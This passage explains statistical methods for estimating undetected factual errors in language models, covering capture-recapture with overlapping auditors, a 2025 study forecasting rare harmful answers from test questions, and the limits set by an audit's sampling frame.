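The method assumes that an error on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This assumption fails when both auditors overlook the same subjects. Suppose there are 200 errors, but both auditors ask only about well-known people and places, which account for 80 of them. If they still find 40 and 30, about 40 × 30/80 = 15 should be on both lists, and the formula gives an estimate of 80. The first auditor then appears to have found half of the errors, although 120 are in subjects neither auditor examined. If the auditors had instead divided the subjects between them, the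 overlap would be too small and the estimate too high.

Two language models often make the same mistakes, so they are likely to miss the same errors, and an estimate of what was missed based on them would probably be too low. A better pair might be a person who reads random entries from a database and a program that looks for contradictions. Both would still miss an error about something that isn't in the database.

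### Forecasting rare answers

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. A company may test a model on 1,000 questions and then release it to users who ask billions. Most of the test questions may never produce the unwanted answer, but each has some probability of doing so, which the researchers could measure even when it was very small.

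They found that the highest probabilities follow a regular pattern as the number of questions grows. If Q(n) is the probability that only one question in n exceeds, then for large n

−ln Q(n) = C / n^α

where C and α are constants. The researchers estimated these from the ten highest probabilities in the test. For example, suppose one question in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of producing the unwanted answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. Then −ln Q falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which is a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more gives 3.89, so among 100,000 questions the worst should have about a 2% chance.

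The researchers tested the method on harmful answers from two Claude models and their base versions. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low in 72%.

It's unclear how well this method would work for false beliefs. It relies on questions that almost produce the unwanted answer, because the small probabilities of that answer help predict larger ones on other questions. But a model with a stable false belief about one person's birthday could be right about everyone else's, so questions about other birthdays may not help predict the error. The forecast also needs a definition of the unwanted answer, and "any false claim" would work only if the auditor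 could reliably recognise one.

### What the estimates leave out

Jones and colleagues assume that the test questions come from the same source as the questions users will ask. Every estimate in this section needs a similar assumption about its sampling frame, the set of questions or entities from which an audit can draw. Finding no errors in a sample of 1,000 triples limits the error rate among triples in that database, but not among beliefs about superstitions, grammar or the people for whom the model returned an empty list. Good–Turing predicts the new kinds of error that more of the same sampling would find, and capture–recapture estimates the number of errors that both auditors had some chance of finding.

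Suppose a database covers half of what users ask about, and a random sample puts the error rate in that half below 0.3%. The other half could be entirely wrong, so the only guaranteed limit on the overall error rate is just over 50%. Nobody would expect a rate that high, but that expectation comes from general experience with the model, not from the sample.

An auditor can learn something about what the database leaves out by sampling from a second frame. For example, they could collect 50 errors that users have reported and check how many concern entities in the database. If only ten do, the database probably doesn't cover most of the errors users run into. User reports are also incomplete, though, because people report only the errors they notice.
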